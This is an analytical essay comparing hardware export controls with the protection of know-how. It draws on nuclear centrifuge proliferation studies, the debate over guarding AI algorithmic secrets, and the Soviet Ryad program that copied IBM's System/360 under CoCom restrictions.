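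The political scientist Robert Farley objected that China was ahead of every country except the United States in stealth technology. The Gillis replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that China's industry was behind in stealth and in other technologies a modern fighter needs, such as jet engines and aerospace software. Both points can be true, because a country can trail the leader and still overtake everyone else. Its neighbors may care more about whether it has overtaken them than whether it has matched the leader.

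China has also kept advancing. In *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), MITRE, a research organization that works for the American government, quotes the Pentagon's 2021 assessment that China was at or near the frontier in many advanced technologies. The report still lists the difficulty of copying advanced technology among the limits on China's strategy. The Gillis' argument explains why stolen plans don't produce an equal weapon quickly, but it is less useful for predicting how long a large country that also does its own research will stay behind. It also doesn't clearly favor controls on knowledge over controls on machines, since an aircraft industry needs test facilities and specialized factories as well as experienced engineers.

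### Documents, people and machines

If the decisive knowledge is tacit, keeping documents secret will delay a rival only a little. Governments that accept the argument should worry more about who teaches whom. Dennis gives an example from physics in the 1930s, when researchers at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Builders elsewhere often couldn't make one work without help from somebody trained at Berkeley. Merle Tuve, an outstanding experimental physicist in Washington, hired a Berkeley graduate to make sure his cyclotron would work.

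After the Soviet collapse, the United States feared that unemployed weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad, and it paid many of them to do peaceful research at home. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, argued that this policy focused on scientists leaving when it should have focused on foreigners coming to train. The feared exodus to hostile states never happened. Countries that built nuclear weapons, or made significant progress toward them, almost always relied on their own scientists, many of whom they had first sent abroad to train. Five heads of South African laboratories had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and one of them later ran the country's Atomic Energy Board. By 2003, Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites, while foreign governments were mostly watching for Russians leaving.

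Carrigan therefore wanted governments to share much more information about who was going where to train. The pattern is persuasive, but it comes from countries whose programs went fairly well. Testing it would require comparing them with countries that trained people abroad and made no progress. The rule about recruiting foreigners also has exceptions. Dennis cites reports that Iran brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach a specialized skill.

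Controls on people are hard to enforce, for some of the same reasons that regulators find hardware attractive to control. The Bucy panel worried about Americans working as consultants in communist countries and about students from those countries training at American institutes. Export law already covered both if the technology was American, but the people involved might not know that, and the government might never hear of the arrangement. People can also learn much of what a nuclear program needs through legitimate work. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that engineers can learn relevant skills in civilian nuclear power, which a ban on weapons training wouldn't prevent.

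Tacit knowledge can also become part of equipment over time. Dennis describes PCR, a method of copying DNA, which at first depended on having a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into machines that laboratories could buy and train staff to run. A government that wanted to restrict PCR would have had to control people in the early years, but would have done better to control the machines once they were on sale. The same process can turn know-how into something like the Bucy panel's keystone equipment, which may partly explain why Flynn could treat chipmaking machines as the best target even though decades of experience had gone into them.

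But buying the machine doesn't always supply the missing skill. Iraq bought a lot of specialized equipment for its nuclear weapons program before 1991, but a lack of skilled personnel still held the program back, as MacKenzie and Spinardi describe. PCR machines worked for ordinary laboratories because their makers had standardized the whole task, while nuclear equipment left the Iraqis much to work out for themselves.

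The Bucy panel was right that a government can't recall know-how after releasing it, but the recipient can lose it. People forget what they don't practice, and MacKenzie and Spinardi note that a skill may die out if nobody teaches it to a new generation. A rival that received training once and then stopped working on the technology might lose much of the benefit. That is unlikely if the rival has a large, active program, because its engineers will be practicing every day.

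### Algorithmic secrets

In AI, the equivalent argument is that governments and companies should guard algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that produce better models from the same amount of compute. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series published in June 2024. He thought securing these secrets was then even more urgent than securing model weights, because researchers were already developing the methods that much more powerful systems would depend on. He estimated that stealing them could be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster at least ten times larger. He considered security at the leading American companies far too weak to prevent such theft.

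The Bucy panel reasoned similarly about sudden advances. A new method is easiest to protect while few people understand it, and a rival that gets it can use it in everything it builds afterward. At the rate of progress Ho and colleagues estimated, a rival using year-old methods would need about six times as much compute to keep up. Secrecy can protect only part of that advantage, because researchers publish some improvements and rivals discover others independently.

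In 2026, AI developers are among the main supporters of controlling know-how, at least in practice. Anthropic's redactions in the METR assessment protected information from all other developers, including American ones, so its secrecy may serve a national policy of slowing China without having been designed to do so.

How a rival could obtain these secrets depends on what kind of knowledge they are. Some may be like the key to the hydrogen bomb, an idea that a capable rival could use after hearing a sentence or two. A company has to guard conversations and documents closely to protect such an idea, because a single leak could end its advantage. Other secrets may be more like the practical knowledge that the British team lacked, made up of thousands of small judgments about how to run experiments and what to do when training goes wrong. A rival would then gain more from hiring several of the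 people who wrote a document than from stealing it.

Either way, companies may not keep their secrets reliably. The Bucy panel studied whether commercial self-interest would protect American know-how without government controls, and found that it failed in three of the four industries. Some firm was usually willing to sell what its competitors considered proprietary, in return for cash or the promise of exclusive access to a communist market. Jet engines had been the exception, because there were few suppliers and new products took a long time and huge investments to develop, but the panel thought that even this restraint was breaking down. The leading AI developers are also few and have invested heavily, though they release new models much faster than anyone develops a jet engine. Know-how can also reach a competitor without being sold, when researchers change employers.

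## The case that neither control decides the outcome

Some people who study nuclear proliferation think that denial delays a weapons program, but that the result depends mostly on the country itself: whether its leaders really want the weapon, what its industry can make and how well it manages its scientists. They therefore doubt that outsiders can do a lot to determine how fast a rival succeeds, which is a premise of both the case for guarding machines and the case for guarding know-how.

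These skeptics disagree about why neither control decides the outcome. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who once advised the State Department, thinks one route to the bomb has become easy enough for almost any state. The political scientists Jacques Hymans and Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer think a badly run state still finds the bomb very hard to build, whatever it buys.

### Kemp's survey of centrifuge programs

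Kemp's argument concerns the gas centrifuge, a spinning machine that enriches uranium by separating the isotope that weapons need from the more common one. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) reviewed the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and asked whether a country could build the basic 1960s machine without foreign assistance or any material that exporters could control. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said the work covered 21 programs and drew on interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He also found support for his argument in once-secret American and British government studies.

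Fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", according to Nextgov's *Expert*, a news report on the study. Kemp thought that many or most developing countries could now find the same resources. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that thirteen of the twenty countries built enrichment facilities without outside help, and that several others could have done so. The two counts seem to measure different things, since a small program can still have a foreign adviser.

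Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), estimated that by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. The Livermore report from the same decade allowed for a staff of several hundred to produce fissile material.

Countries could also develop centrifuges quickly. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that countries working on their own took an average of two years to complete a simple design. Pakistan took six years to complete a more complicated one, based on plans A.Q. Khan had stolen. Both figures cover only the centrifuge design, and a country would still have to build a plant, keep it running and make a weapon.

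In 2017 he added the histories of nine countries that apparently weren't pursuing nuclear weapons at the time but became able to make them. Australia's program started with two engineers and had no more than six researchers in its first three years. Brazil's started with 10 to 20 people and eventually grew to between 100 and 150. He concluded that public information and basic technology were enough, and that neither secrecy nor technology controls could reliably prevent a country from using them, which counts against denying either know-how or hardware.

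He also tested whether experience with an older type of centrifuge had helped countries develop the newer one. The average saving was about nine days, with a margin of error of nearly a year. This is weak evidence against the importance of tacit knowledge, because the test can't rule out a saving of several months, which would have mattered in such short programs.

Kemp's explanation is that the technology needed for nuclear weapons has stayed the same while most countries' industries have improved. This is almost the reverse of the Gillis' argument that weapons have become harder to copy, but both can be right. A fighter aircraft has to compete with the other side's latest aircraft, whereas a bomb made with 1960s centrifuges is still as destructive. Controls should therefore work better against a rival that has to keep up with improving technology than against one that only has to reach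 a fixed level.

Kemp wants governments to pay more attention to why states seek nuclear weapons. Most countries that learned to build centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. In the MIT News interview, he suggested that they valued their economic and security ties with countries that opposed proliferation, and that many were satisfied with knowing they could build a bomb if they needed to. He therefore recommended reducing the threats that make states feel they need the weapon. For states that want it as a status symbol, he hoped to create a norm under which leaders would expect to be vilified for seeking it.

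Kemp took the norm against chemical weapons as a precedent, saying that the few dictators who had built them became outcasts and eventually lost power. This oversimplifies the history, since the United States and the Soviet Union both built enormous chemical arsenals without becoming outcasts. Norms may be much weaker against powerful states than Kemp's example implies.

Kemp would keep controls, which he thinks can still restrict access to better centrifuges and other routes to the bomb. Jenkins adds that controls force a country to spend time solving problems that a supplier would have solved for it.

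### Programs that fail whatever they buy

The record of weapons projects suggests that the bomb has not become easy to build. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans lists 17 projects in which national leaders had definitely decided to build a nuclear explosive. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded by the time he wrote, and those three took about 17 years on average. Iran's was still unresolved after a quarter of a century.

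The 17-year average shouldn't carry much weight, because it comes from three very different projects. South Africa took five years, Pakistan 18 and North Korea 29. Hymans warns that all such lists are unreliable, because governments hide their projects and scholars disagree about what counts as one. But he says other lists show the same trends. The rise in failures is also too large to disappear if one or two countries were reclassified.

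Neither inexperience nor lack of money explains the failures. Most of the later projects began in countries that had already run a research reactor for years, whereas the first nuclear powers were working in a completely new field. Hymans reports in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that the countries that failed had higher average incomes per person when they started than the countries that succeeded.

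Export controls are a more plausible explanation for the failures, because the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group both began work in the 1970s, when the projects that later failed started to appear. Hymans replies that inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s, and that the IAEA and Western intelligence services didn't know about Iraq's huge project until after the 1991 Gulf War. This is a good reason not to give controls most of the credit. But even a weak control could badly damage a program that was already struggling, as Kemp argues about Libya and possibly Iraq.

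Hymans mostly blames management. In the first four nuclear powers, including Stalin's Soviet Union, scientists and engineers had enough control over their own work to make technical decisions on technical grounds. He thinks strong state institutions protect this independence by making it harder for a leader to interfere. Where one man's personal rule has replaced such institutions, he can promote flatterers and demand the impossible, and nobody can easily stop him. A leader who badly wants the bomb will probably interfere more, which can slow the project.

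China looks like an exception. Mao's personal rule was about as disruptive as any, but China held its first nuclear test nine years after the project began, three years ahead of the original target. Hymans credits this speed to Nie Rongzhen, the general in charge, who protected the scientists from politics. Hymans thinks a merely competent manager would not have finished before the Cultural Revolution of 1966, when the government sent many leading scientists to work on farms.

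That may well be true, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a badly governed country succeeds, Hymans can always look for an unusually good manager, and a project that failed will seem badly managed in hindsight. The theory would be more convincing if somebody had judged the quality of management in each project before knowing how it ended.

Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, also blames personal rule, but for nearly the opposite reason. Drawing on archives and fieldwork, she found that scientists ran the Iraqi and Libyan programs without interference most of the time. The two dictators had weakened their states to protect their own power, so they had nobody who could plan a complicated project or check on its progress. Their scientists told them only part of what was going wrong. Hymans's account suggests that such leaders should leave the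 experts alone, but on Braut-Hegghammer's account these two mostly had, and their programs needed better oversight.

### How far the two explanations conflict

Kemp and Hymans disagree partly because Kemp counts a program as successful when it has a working centrifuge, and Hymans when it has a working bomb. Brazil is a success by Kemp's standard, since its government announced in 1987 that it had enriched uranium, but Hymans lists it as a failure because its leaders abandoned the weapons project after 12 years.

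Kemp and Hymans also looked at different kinds of countries. Kemp's survey includes Australia, Italy and Sweden, which had capable industries and well-run governments. Most of the post-1970 projects on Hymans's list were in developing countries. The record of small teams in Australia is fairly weak evidence of what a similar team could have done in Libya.

Kemp and Hymans still disagree about how often poor research management will hold programs back. Kemp accepts that a country has to know how to run a research program, but expects this to stop only "a small subset of future proliferators". Hymans expects most developing countries to have trouble. Kemp's own histories give Hymans some support. Japan was one of the nine countries, and Kemp attributed part of its slow progress to engineers who felt unable to contradict their superiors. If deference could delay a rich democracy with excellent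 engineers, good research management may be less common than Kemp assumes.

Kemp's argument has the least direct support in the countries that worry governments most. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on illicit procurement, concluded that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges by themselves and relied on foreign suppliers. Kemp could answer that they made the task harder by choosing complicated foreign designs when a simpler machine would have been enough. That is plausible for Pakistan, but nobody can check how it would have managed with the simpler machine.

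North Korea is a hard case for every explanation. Its government was poor, isolated and heavily centered on its leader, yet it built the bomb. Kemp and the analyst Joshua Pollack studied its patents, scientific articles and propaganda, and Quartz reported their evidence that it could make centrifuge technology domestically by 2009. So bad institutions and export controls together didn't stop it. But Hymans dates the project to 1980, and 29 years is a long time if the technology is easy to make.

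### Where the spread of a technology stalls

Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, offers a way to fit these explanations together. Montgomery divides the spread of a technology into four stages, each of which can go wrong for different reasons:

| Stage | What happens | What can limit the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | New users gain access to the technology | Export controls, cyber security, sabotage, monitoring |
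| Adoption | They put it into production or widespread use | Lack of tacit knowledge, complexity, low absorptive capacity |
| Integration | They change their existing systems to make use of it | Poor governance, weak motivation, dependence on foreign suppliers |
| Stabilization | Other states try to contain or reverse the effects | Arms control, stronger norms, confidence-building measures |

Most of the controls in earlier debates work at the first stage, by keeping drawings and machines away from a rival. A ban on training would mainly affect the second. Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer mostly describe trouble at the third stage, which a foreign government can make worse but can't easily create.

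The stages also show why some countries that had the technology did little with it. Montgomery thinks a lack of motivation kept Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, Australia and West Germany from going beyond exploring the idea of a weapon. Brazil and Argentina went a little further before stopping. A list of which countries got the bomb doesn't separate governments that lost interest from those that couldn't do the work.

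Montgomery makes the bolder claim that Khan's network slowed proliferation overall, because its customers received a difficult design without the skills to use it, and their purchases gave foreign intelligence services something to track. The point about tracking seems stronger. Montgomery supports the point about the design with Kemp's comparison, in which Pakistan took six years and countries working alone averaged two, but also observes that countries seeking help are often the least able to use it. Pakistan might have been slower than Australia with any design, so the comparison doesn't show that the stolen plans delayed it by four years.

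A restriction on machines may still be useful even if the rival gets some of them, because a buyer who has to use smugglers and front companies can reveal its program to outsiders. A country that builds everything at home, as the small programs Kemp describes did, gives outsiders much less to notice.

### What a few years can be worth

Kemp's survey largely leaves out countries that gave up on centrifuges early or never tried, many of which probably had less industry and fewer engineers. The success rate he found is therefore a poor guide to how an average country would do. The directors he interviewed may also have played down foreign help out of pride.

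This doesn't refute Kemp's main point. Even a few successes by tiny teams show that the basic machine doesn't require a large industrial effort, and it would be rash to rely on controls alone to stop a competent country. But the claim about "nearly all states" in his abstract extends well beyond the countries that chose to try.

A second objection is that buying time may be all a government needs. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam Hussein hadn't invaded Kuwait in 1990. If that is right, any earlier delay of even a few years was extremely valuable, because the war that followed the invasion ended the program. Hymans disagrees, arguing that the program was too badly managed to be close to a breakthrough. The value of the delay depends on which of them is right, and no supplier in the 1980s could have known that there would be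 a war.

Delay also gives leaders time to change their minds. Jenkins counts nine members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty known or suspected to have engaged in secret nuclear activities, and all but Iraq and Syria abandoned those activities voluntarily or under persuasion. The count evidently leaves out North Korea, which tested a bomb after withdrawing from the treaty, so the record is less encouraging than the count suggests.

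Controls may also have kept some governments from starting. Knox and Squassoni (2021) describe a 1963 Defense Department memo that predicted eight more nuclear powers, for a total of twelve. The memo listed cost among the possible deterrents, along with legal restrictions, moral pressure and a lack of military need. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Knox and Squassoni report that most observers mainly credit the Nonproliferation Treaty, and nobody knows how much cost contributed.

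Export controls can raise the cost of a program, so controlling technology can also influence motives, which Kemp treats as separate. Controls may work best against the least determined governments, since a government that fears for its survival will probably accept the higher cost.

### Four questions that divide the three views

People who favor controlling hardware tend to think designs are of little use to a country without the industry to build from them, and the Bucy panel agreed. The programs Kemp describes are evidence against this view, since published information was enough for several small teams to build basic centrifuges. That was possible partly because a basic centrifuge demands so little from a country's industry. A design for something that needs hundreds of specialized suppliers, such as a mainframe computer, should help a country without them much less.

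Some machines help buyers who lack knowledge, if the manufacturer has already built most of the skill into them, as with the PCR machines that Dennis describes. But Libya spent enormous sums on equipment and got almost nowhere. The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale doesn't show whether machines alone would have been enough, because the suppliers' engineers spent so long teaching their customers. Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer would add that even machines and teachers together may not help if nobody can organize the work.

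Flynn's argument implies that software and ideas will leak before machines do, but hardware leaks too, as when Kongsberg illegally exported control systems for 13 years. A leaked machine may do less lasting harm than leaked knowledge, because its new owner will eventually need spare parts and can lose the supplier. In the centrifuge case Kemp describes, the basic knowledge has been public for so long that guarding it now would achieve very little.

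*Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that control regimes grow over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect, so later years of delay may take more effort to gain than earlier ones. WiredGov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that American controls on chips and hardware alone won't prevent China from developing advanced AI further, though the controls are meant to gain time. Supporters of either kind of denial can accept that and still think a few years' delay is worthwhile. The skeptics' evidence suggests that how much to sacrifice for a delay should depend on the rival. A badly run program may collapse during the delay, while a well-run country with a strong motive will probably use the time to learn to do without its suppliers.

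## Soviet copies of IBM mainframes: designs without the industry to build them

In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its East European allies set up a program called Ryad (Russian for "row" or "series") to copy System/360, IBM's family of mainframe computers. They could get the designs fairly easily, since IBM had published much of the information and some of the allies had legally bought the machines, but making the parts was much harder. Ryad is therefore a good test of how useful explicit knowledge is to a country without the industry to apply it.

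### The choice of System/360

At the start of 1970, the Soviet Union had about 5,500 computers and the United States had 62,500, according to *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2*, a history of Soviet computing. Many Soviet machines couldn't share programs. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, reports that users had to maintain their own hardware and often modified it, so even two computer centers with the same model might be unable to exchange software.

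IBM's customers had much less of this trouble. System/360, which IBM announced in 1964, came in a range of sizes, and a program written for one model would run on any larger one. By 1970 IBM had built more than 35,000 of them. Goodman estimated that IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars and tens of thousands of years of work writing software. A country whose computers could run those programs would get most of that work for free.

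The main argument for copying IBM was that Ryad computers could then run IBM's software. A government commission recommended using IBM's architecture for this reason in January 1967, according to *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, a memoir by Przhijalkovskiy, who became the program's chief designer in 1977. A computer's architecture is what programmers have to know about it, such as its instructions and the way it stores numbers and letters, so two computers can have the same architecture but completely different circuits.

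The Soviets' own designs weren't very promising. Engineers in Penza had developed a family of three computers, the Ural series, but Goodman doubts that factories built more than 1,000 of them, and they handled business records badly. The best Soviet computer, the BESM-6, calculated about ten times as fast as any other model in regular production. But it had too little memory, and the ministry in charge complained that its designers weren't interested in developing a family of compatible computers.

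In 1969 B. I. Rameev, who had designed the Ural series and was a deputy chief designer of Ryad, proposed a different foreign model, a similar architecture from the American company RCA that ICL in Britain and Siemens in West Germany used under license. Those computers were available in the Soviet Union, and Przhijalkovskiy recalls that the Europeans were ready to help Soviet engineers develop their own. Officials rejected the proposal that December because work on the IBM version was well under way and IBM had better software. They gave up a chance to learn from foreign engineers in exchange for a larger library of programs, roughly the opposite of what the Bucy panel's ranking of transfer methods would suggest. But Western governments might have blocked the help anyway.

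### From prototypes to production

Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland joined the Ryad program in 1968 and 1969. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) describes them as reluctant, since they had their own computer plans and four of them held licenses for Western designs that didn't fit with Ryad. Hungary and Czechoslovakia each got its own model included in the family, but these two models could run few of the programs written for the others. Romania and Cuba joined later and contributed little.

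The first Ryad prototypes appeared in 1971 and production began in 1972. Goodman reports that the factory in Minsk built only a small batch of the first model, the ES-1020, and took the machines back for redesign within two months. By Soviet accounts, 300,000 people were working on Ryad, while the whole American computer industry employed about 172,000.

The CIA inferred from officials' remarks that they had hoped to be building 3,000 to 5,000 Ryads a year by 1975, and predicted that they would manage a few hundred. In roughly its first five years the program produced about 5,000 computers. The total had passed 15,000 when production ended in 1998. The agency's 1973 estimates show why the planners' target was out of reach. Even 3,000 of the simplest models a year would have required far more components than Soviet industry was making:

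| Component | Needed for 3,000 Ryads a year | Estimated Soviet output in 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuits (chips) | 50–60 million | 30–40 million |
| Magnetic memory cores | 6 billion bits | 2 billion bits |
| Magnetic disk units | 10,000 | Negligible |

Ryad also had to share the good chips with weapons manufacturers. Meanwhile the Minsk factory, which was supposed to switch to Ryads, planned to triple its output of the Minsk-32, an obsolete computer that still used individual transistors.

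### Copying IBM layer by layer

The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) provides the best evidence of what the copying achieved. It compares the Ryad and IBM families from the control panels down to the circuits.

The architecture was the most successful part of the copy. Ryad computers had the same instructions and data formats as IBM's. East German engineers loaded an unmodified IBM operating system into their ES-1040, and it ran applications without problems. But Hungarian engineers failed to run an IBM program on the Soviet-designed ES-1020, so the match wasn't perfect. Goodman calls the result a functional duplicate, meaning that IBM software would run on it but IBM spare parts wouldn't fit. He adds that nobody had copied a major computer down to its components.

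Soviet designers copied their circuits from a series of Texas Instruments chips rather than from IBM, and their first circuit diagrams were identical to the American ones. But the factories had trouble making the chips. One of the transistors in each circuit tended to saturate, which made it slow to switch off. American manufacturers dealt with this by adding gold to exactly the right part of the chip, which required process control that Soviet factories probably lacked. Soviet designers instead added an extra transistor to each circuit and got about the same speed as the basic American chips. Texas Instruments' own version with an extra transistor ran almost twice as fast. The CIA judged this part of Soviet chipmaking to be five to seven years behind.

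The ES-1050, a large model, had worse problems. Its designers used a faster type of circuit, probably because Soviet factories couldn't make the ordinary type run at the necessary speed. The faster circuits ran extremely hot, and the computer was still slower than any American one that used them. The designers also mounted the chips on circuit boards with 12 layers, while American engineers typically used no more than four for a similar number of chips. A great deal of Western literature had praised multilayer boards, and the Soviet designers may not have heard that American manufacturers had since lost some of their enthusiasm because every added layer meant more defective boards. For long periods after installation, some ES-1050s barely worked.

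This mistake illustrates the limits of explicit knowledge. Engineers publish articles about a promising technique more readily than they report that they have stopped using it. A Soviet designer with a friend at an American computer company might have learned in conversation that the technique had been dropped.

IBM's microcode was "practically useless" for Ryad, in the CIA's words, because Ryad's circuits ran at different speeds from IBM's. Microcode is the lowest layer of software. It breaks each instruction into the small steps that the circuits carry out, so it has to match their speed. AI developers face a milder version of this problem when they move software to another maker's chips. Some evidence suggests that the ES-1020's designers tried to use IBM's microcode anyway, and that this caused the failures of the first machines. They then had to write their own.

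The operating system was easier to reuse, but Western experts thought that adapting it took about as long as IBM had taken to write it, even though the programmers had IBM's code and documentation. Differences in the hardware caused many small problems, and managers struggled to motivate talented young people to translate someone else's program line by line. The programmers also lacked experience in assembling and testing a large software system, which the CIA thought they couldn't easily get from reading. The finished system kept IBM's commands in English, so some operators needed a dictionary.

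Application programs, such as those for payroll or reservations, were the easiest to get. The Soviet Union had plenty of them but was slow to use them. Goodman mentions that the computers were short of memory, that too few people were trained to adapt the programs, and that there was a growing realization that much of the software didn't suit Soviet enterprises.

### Why better information didn't close the gap

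The CIA concluded that IBM's technical information, both public and proprietary, had helped Ryad's developers more than studying actual IBM computers had. It also expected them to fall further behind the West. Their products had been about seven years behind in the mid-1970s, and it forecast that in the late 1980s they would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, a gap of about 15 years.

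The forecast probably overstates the change. It compares computers on the market in the 1970s with computers in use in the late 1980s, and organizations keep old computers for years. But Przhijalkovskiy, who had good reason to defend the program, also wrote that Soviet components fell behind foreign ones at an increasing rate.

The Soviet Union fell further behind despite its good information because not knowing what to build was no longer holding its program back. A copier has to find out what to build and then learn to manufacture it. Manuals and published articles greatly shortened the first stage. Soviet designers could see from them which of many possible computers had already worked, and so avoided developing ones that wouldn't. The second stage depended on factories, and it took longer as chips became more intricate.

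Finished sample machines also helped mainly with the first stage, and much of what they revealed was already in the manuals. The CIA noted in 1973 that smuggled IBM computers probably shortened the path to a Soviet prototype but did nothing to reduce the work of going from the laboratory to mass production. To mass-produce computers, the Soviet Union needed production equipment and people who could run it.

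The Soviet Union could get some kinds of production equipment more easily than others, which allows a rough comparison. In July 1971 the CIA reported that CoCom and American controls had so far denied it the technology for mass-producing chips and high-precision circuit boards. But it soon obtained equipment for making circuit boards. By 1973 it had bought several dozen etching machines, mostly from the United States, along with British presses and drills and reportedly two complete French factories. Later a French company helped build a $55 million plant in Minsk that made a million eight-layer boards a year. Przhijalkovskiy calls the plant the biggest in Europe and says it supplied the whole program.

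Soviet buyers acquired a lot of Western chipmaking machinery, some of it illegally, but by 1973 they had not managed to buy a complete chip plant. Circuit boards improved while chips remained the program's main weakness, as one would expect if the embargo on chip plants was having an effect. But chips are much harder to make than circuit boards, so Soviet industry might have struggled with them even in a French factory.

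A Polish computer gives stronger evidence that components were the limit. In 1974 engineers in Wrocław completed the ES-1032, which had the same architecture as the Soviet models but used the full range of chips from Texas Instruments. The Soviet equivalents of these chips performed half as well and didn't include the denser types. The ES-1032 fitted its processor, memory and data channels into one cabinet, while the Soviet ES-1022 and ES-1033 needed three. It also carried out 180,000 operations a second, compared with 80,000 for the ES-1022, and used slightly less power.

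Przhijalkovskiy thought only the quality of the components could explain the difference. His explanation is mostly convincing, though the Polish team had also worked outside the joint program and ignored several of its design standards, which may have helped. Soviet rules forbade foreign components that had no Soviet equivalent, and the ES-1032 caused a fierce argument at the top of the government. Officials eventually admitted the machine to the Ryad family, but the Soviet Union never imported it.

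The Polish case also shows that the value of a finished good depends on how many the buyer can get. A steady supply of American chips let Polish engineers build a much better computer without knowing how to make the chips, while a few chips would have taught a Soviet factory very little about making them. So an embargo on finished goods may do little to prevent copying but still badly hurt a rival that wants to use the goods.

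### Central planning and the other causes

Weaknesses in Soviet industry, as well as the embargo, held back Soviet chips. According to Przhijalkovskiy, the chemical industry couldn't reliably supply the plastic that sealed them, so they often failed. In the late 1970s Ryad's designers wanted gate arrays, chips that a factory makes in a standard pattern and then wires differently for each purpose. A large computer needed several hundred types in small numbers, and the electronics factories resisted making them because they would have earned nothing from such short runs. Amdahl in the United States and Fujitsu in Japan had been selling computers with gate arrays since 1976. Przhijalkovskiy says that Soviet factories didn't mass-produce gate arrays in time for the third generation of Ryads, which appeared in 1983 and 1984.

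The Defense Ministry also insisted that every Ryad computer be able to survive a blast, which made all of them heavier and more expensive, though the ministry bought at most a fifth of them.

Goodman writes that planning also weakened the incentive to make computers useful. Planners judged factories mainly by how many processors they produced, so managers had little reason to bother with printers, spare parts or repairs. Replacing a faulty part could take a year. For reasons unrelated to export controls, an agricultural institute in Uzbekistan kept its ES-1020 for three years in a room without air conditioning, where it overheated and worked about three hours a day against a norm of 15.

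Galeev and Sastry give more weight to Soviet agencies bidding against each other for the same Western computers. Ministries also asked several intelligence services to obtain identical machines. This waste probably explains little of Ryad's lag, since its designers already had the information they needed and sample machines were less useful to them.

More seriously, copying itself may have put the Soviet Union behind. In *Minding the Gap*, a master's thesis on Western export controls, Cappiello (2010) argues that the 1967 decision abandoned promising domestic research and made Soviet progress depend on the country's main adversary. In her account, the government turned away from domestic research within months of the United States allowing some computer production lines to be sold to Eastern Europe. If she is right, loosening a control can slow a rival by tempting it to stop inventing. This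 would be the reverse of Flynn's Sunway TaihuLight example, in which a tighter control pushed China to develop its own processors.

The timing is weak evidence for this, because the Soviet commission had recommended IBM's architecture, on account of its software, almost a year before the government's final decision. Cappiello also quotes Mikhail Sulim, the official who had started Ryad, as later saying that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one". She takes this as regret about abandoning native research, but Sulim had supported Rameev's proposal in 1969, so he may have been thinking of the British and German computers.

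The dates of earlier Soviet computers are a bigger problem for the argument. The pairs in this table aren't exact equivalents, but they give a rough idea of how the lag developed:

| Step | First in the West | Soviet Union | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored-program electronic computer | 1949 | 1951 | 2 |
| Large transistorized computer | 1958 | 1964 | 6 |
| System/360 and the first Ryads | 1965 | 1972 | 7 |
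| System/370 and the second Ryads | 1970–71 | 1978–79 | 8 |
| Mainframes with gate arrays | 1976 | After 1984 | More than 8 |

Most of the lag had appeared by 1964, when Soviet engineers were still working mainly from their own designs. Goodman attributes much of the delay with transistors to a lack of interest. The Soviet military could have had better computers sooner if it had pressed for them, but it evidently had other priorities.

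Copying also doesn't necessarily make a lag grow. A copier that starts work when each new model comes out and always takes seven years will stay seven years behind. The lag grows only if each copy takes longer than the last. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites the historian Chris Miller's argument that copying condemned the Soviet Union to backwardness, because the technology had moved on by the time its engineers had reproduced a Western plant. That explains why a pure copier never catches up, but the growth of the Soviet lag needs another explanation, such as chips becoming harder to manufacture.

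Other companies copied IBM's architecture and did well. Amdahl and Fujitsu both sold computers that could run IBM's programs, and they had gate arrays before IBM did. They had excellent components and customers who could buy from someone else. The Soviet Union might have copied IBM fairly successfully if it had had such components and customers.

Copying had the drawback of tying the allies to whatever IBM did next. The CIA expected IBM to move more of its operating system into proprietary microcode, which would be harder to obtain, and predicted that Soviet intelligence would start spying on IBM itself to keep up. But the native alternative would have used the same Soviet chips, and the Ural computers gave little reason to expect better results from it. It's hard to see how it would have produced more than 15,000 usable machines.

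### Did CoCom work?

Galeev and Sastry write that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", though they later call its results mixed. *Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that the Soviet Union "was thwarted less by CoCom than by itself". The two accounts agree on most of the facts, including widespread smuggling and a Soviet economy that made poor use of what it got.

Some of the disagreement is about CoCom's purpose. *Hard Then, Harder Now* points out that CoCom clearly failed if the aim was to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal. The West did keep a lead in advanced military technology, if that was the aim. Galeev and Sastry don't try to separate CoCom's effect from that of the Soviet economy, so in judging CoCom favorably they are mainly saying that the West stayed ahead.

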